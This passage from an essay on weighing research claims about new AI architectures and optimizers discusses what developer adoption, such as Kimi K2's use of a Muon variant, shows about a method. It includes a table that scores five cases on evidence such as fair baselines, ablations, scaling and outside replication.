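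A developer who uses a new method in an expensive training run could lose the whole run if the method fails, so adoption is better evidence than funding. Wen and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers had rarely used most of the new optimizers in large training runs, despite the twofold gains their inventors claimed. The notable exception was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which used a variant of Muon. Kimi K2 is far larger than any model in Wen's tests, so Moonshot's choice is a reason to doubt the projection that Muon's advantage disappears at 7 billion parameters.

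But adoption doesn't show which benefit the developer wanted, as the spread of hybrids without sign changes illustrates. A developer may also keep an older method because changing the software would cost more than the new method saves.

The table shows how the five cases score on the published evidence. The scores for HRM and the optimizers reflect the later tests by ARC Prize and Wen's team. "Untested" means that the published results don't address the question.

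| Question | HRM | BDH-CQ | Sudoku article | Odyssey-3 | New optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the limit clear? | Partly | Yes, cost | Partly | Partly | Yes, training speed |
| Is the baseline fair? | Partly | No | No | No | Yes, after retuning |
| Does an ablation credit the new part? | No | Partly | No | Untested | Yes |
| Does the gain hold at larger sizes? | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | No, it shrinks |
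| Does it extend to other tasks? | Partly | Untested | Untested | Partly | No clear benchmark gain |
| Is the full cost included? | Yes | Partly | Not applicable | No | Mostly |
| Has an outsider repeated it on new problems? | Yes, with a lower score | No | No | Untested | Partly |
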